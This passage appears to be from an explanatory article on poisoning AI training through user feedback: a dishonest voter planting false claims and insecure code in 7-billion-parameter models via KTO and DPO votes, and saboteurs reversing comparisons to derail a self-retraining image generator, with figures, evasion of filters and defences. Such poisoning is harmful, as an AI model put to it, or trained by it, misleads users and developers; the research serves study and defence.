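A dishonest vote on a leaderboard competes with honest votes on the same models, but in training, a dishonest user can choose a subject that hardly anyone else has voted on. Hillel and colleagues studied a user who could write prompts and vote on the replies of research models with 7 billion parameters, but could not write the replies or change the training program.

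In the main experiments, the researchers tuned a model on 2,000 examples with KTO, the method for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The dishonest user supplied 200 of these (10%), and the rest came from an ordinary collection of feedback. The researchers then gave the model questions with one true and one false answer. The share of false answers rose from 5% to 65% for questions about an invented animal, and from 34% to 81% for false financial news. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only that test would not have noticed the change.

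The false claims appeared much less often when the model had to write its own answers. With 2,000 examples, it did not reliably repeat the claims about the animal or the financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples came from the dishonest user, only 16% of its answers contained the false information. Insecure programming was easier to teach. After just 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen something a model already knows how to do than make it accept a new fact.

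Adding ordinary feedback was a weak defence. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this happens because the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other subjects, such as recipes or travel, and so do not counteract the false claim.

The training method may matter more. With DPO and the same share of poisoned examples, the researchers reported effects of only 11% on the two-answer questions and 5% in written answers. These figures are much lower than those for KTO, though the researchers call the results comparable. They did not test whether limiting each user's votes or removing suspicious accounts would prevent the attack. A filter like BlenderBot's, which removes users whose votes differ from predictions, might have little basis for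 its predictions if nobody else had voted on the subject.

These experiments didn't test a deployed chatbot's training process. Companies don't publish how they filter users' votes, and they may discard most of them or combine them with other rewards that penalise false claims. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about the problem. Their results show that an unfiltered system of this kind could be vulnerable, but not that anyone has used the method to change a commercial model.

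### Sabotaged picks

Dishonest users could also interfere with a retraining loop, in which honest picks would make popular outputs more common. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* considers a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's image generator.

In the earlier example of retraining, a generator started with equal shares of pictures A and B, and users who chose from very large sets liked A twice as much. If 20% of picks come from saboteurs who always choose B, then

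new share of A = 0.8 × 2a/(1 + a),

where a is the current share. It rises from 50% to 53% in the first round and eventually settles at 60%. Without the saboteurs, it would approach 100%. In this example, they hold back the generator's progress but can't reverse it.

Carefully chosen false comparisons did more damage in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated users liked airplanes most, cars second, and so on down to trucks. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a program selected 25,000 of them to retrain it. When the researchers reversed the 20% of comparisons that would mislead the program most, the generator ended up producing mainly unpopular classes, such as horses and ships. Reversing a random 20% had a weaker and less predictable effect. The damage was probably greater than in the simple example because a reward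 model trained on false comparisons can misjudge every image, including those no saboteur has seen.

The images still looked about as good as before, so a quality check would not have revealed the problem. But the attack required a good estimate of what the rival's users liked and control over a fifth of the comparisons, which would be expensive on a service with millions of users. The researchers also assumed they knew how many false choices would reach the training data. They tested the attack on small research models with simulated users, not on a commercial image generator.

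Adding real photographs to the training data limited the damage by bringing the ten classes closer to the equal shares they have in the real data, but it did not make the generator produce what users preferred.

The researchers also discuss removing choices that look unusual, but they did not test this defence, and they designed their attack to avoid standing out. In the example with two types of picture, 20% of users who honestly preferred B every time would have the same effect as the saboteurs. A filter that removed their picks would raise A's share towards 100%, and those users would eventually stop seeing the pictures they liked.
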